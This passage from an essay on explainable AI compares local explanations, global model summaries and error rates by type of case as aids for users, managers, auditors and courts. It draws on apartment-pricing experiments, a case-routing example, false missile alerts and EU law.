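This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Perhaps they looked at each apartment more carefully because they had to price it themselves. The evidence for this is only indirect. Every participant made a first estimate, so there was no comparison group without one, and the experiment also left out the step of guessing the model's prediction.

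In a pilot version, people priced each apartment just before seeing the model's prediction. Those with the visible two-feature model began to give estimates close to the predictions they were about to see, probably because they had learned its weights from earlier apartments. A user's first judgement therefore becomes less independent as they learn the model. A hospital that relied on doctors' first judgements to catch a model's errors could lose some of that protection over time, and the doctors might not notice.

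Warnings about unusual cases had better experimental support, but in practice something has to trigger them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training another model to detect such cases. That model could miss kinds of unusual cases it was not prepared for, and users might take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, hiding a model's internals until a user asks for them.

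Bansal and colleagues tried adapting the explanation to the AI's confidence. When the AI was confident, people saw only the reasons for its answer. Otherwise they also saw reasons for the alternative. This did not significantly improve the teams' accuracy, although people's agreement with the AI seemed to shift in the intended direction. One weakness of the design is that people still see a one-sided explanation when the AI is confident but wrong.

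### One decision, the whole model or its error rates

Users are not the only people who need information about a system. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, distinguishes local explanations, which cover one decision, from global ones, which describe how a model works in general. Error rates by type of case explain nothing about how a model works, but they are often more useful than either kind of explanation:

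| | Reasons for one decision | Summary of the whole model | Error rates by type of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | check the stated facts against the case | anticipate where the system may fail | judge how much to rely on it in this kind of case |
| Manager | investigate a complaint | decide which kinds of case to test | decide which cases the system may handle |
| Auditor | challenge a particular decision | look for forbidden features | compare its mistakes across groups |

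Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are unusual. It is right on 95% of the ordinary cases and 60% of the unusual ones, or 915 cases in all. Staff are right on 85% of the ordinary cases and 80% of the unusual ones, or 845 in all. If the manager gives the ordinary cases to the system and the unusual ones to staff, together they get 855 + 80 = 935 right. The manager can make this choice without an explanation of any single decision, but somebody must be able to recognise the unusual cases in advance.

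Estimating an error rate also requires enough cases with known outcomes. A system that makes no mistakes in 30 unusual cases could still have a true error rate of about 10%. Some outcomes never become known, such as whether a refused borrower would have repaid. And if nobody measures a group separately, its high error rate goes unnoticed in the average.

A summary of the whole model can help managers and auditors choose which groups to separate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw that their model put a large weight on bathrooms, and found their unusual apartments by looking for ones where that weight would lead to an absurd price. Seeing the weights let the researchers predict the mistake before anyone used the model, although users who saw the weights were worse at noticing the mistake. An organisation could therefore give the full model to the people who test it, and warn users when a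 case resembles a failure the testers found.

Explanations of single decisions can lead to the same kind of test. Demichelis mentions an image classifier that confused wolves with snow, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. If an explanation highlights the snow in one picture, a developer can suspect the fault. Someone then has to test the classifier on dogs in snow and wolves on grass to find out how serious the fault is. A manager could then stop its use on winter photographs until the developers had corrected it.

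Explanations can also help developers learn from users. Orgad and colleagues say that clinicians need reasons in terms of medical features, while policymakers need summaries of how the system performs overall. They also say that a clinician's complaint about an unreliable explanation may show engineers how the model fails. Such a complaint can be useful even if the explanation did not improve the clinician's own decision.

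Michie argues that a system's decisions should be refutable as well as scrutable. But users often need evidence from outside the system to refute a decision, and no explanation of the model can supply it. US forces received three false alerts of a Soviet missile attack within eight months in 1979 and 1980. One began when an operator accidentally fed an exercise tape into the warning system. A faithful explanation would have traced the alert to the missiles recorded on the tape, which would have made the false alert more convincing. The officers needed to know where the data came from, or whether independent sensors agreed.

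Managers may still want explanations because staff refuse to use a system without them. Michie describes a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could save lives but gave no reasons. The doctors went on using it only under pressure from higher authority. If explanations persuade people to use an accurate system they would otherwise ignore, the gain could be large, even if the explanations don't help anyone find its errors. Persuading people to use an inaccurate system would do harm, so managers should check the error rates first.

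### Explanations for courts and people affected

A doctor who follows a system's advice may have to defend the decision in court. Michie points out that the doctor would be in difficulty if the only reason was that the machine had recommended it. If an expert system can display its reasoning, a court could examine that reasoning much as it would question a witness. The court would need the reasoning from the time of the decision, because developers may have changed the rules since.

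The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made by algorithms. The apartment experiments suggest that disclosing a full model does not reliably provide this. In the first two experiments, people who saw all the weights of the eight-feature model had more information than anyone else but were the worst at guessing its predictions. A loan applicant who receives a bank's complete formula may likewise learn very little about why the bank refused the loan.

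According to Demichelis, the EU's AI Act, published in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit, to examine them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Explaining single decisions is not enough to meet these duties, which concern the system as a whole. Two applicants can each receive an accurate explanation of why a bank refused them, and neither explanation will show that the bank wrongly refuses one group twice as often as another. The developer has to compare error rates between groups to find that out.
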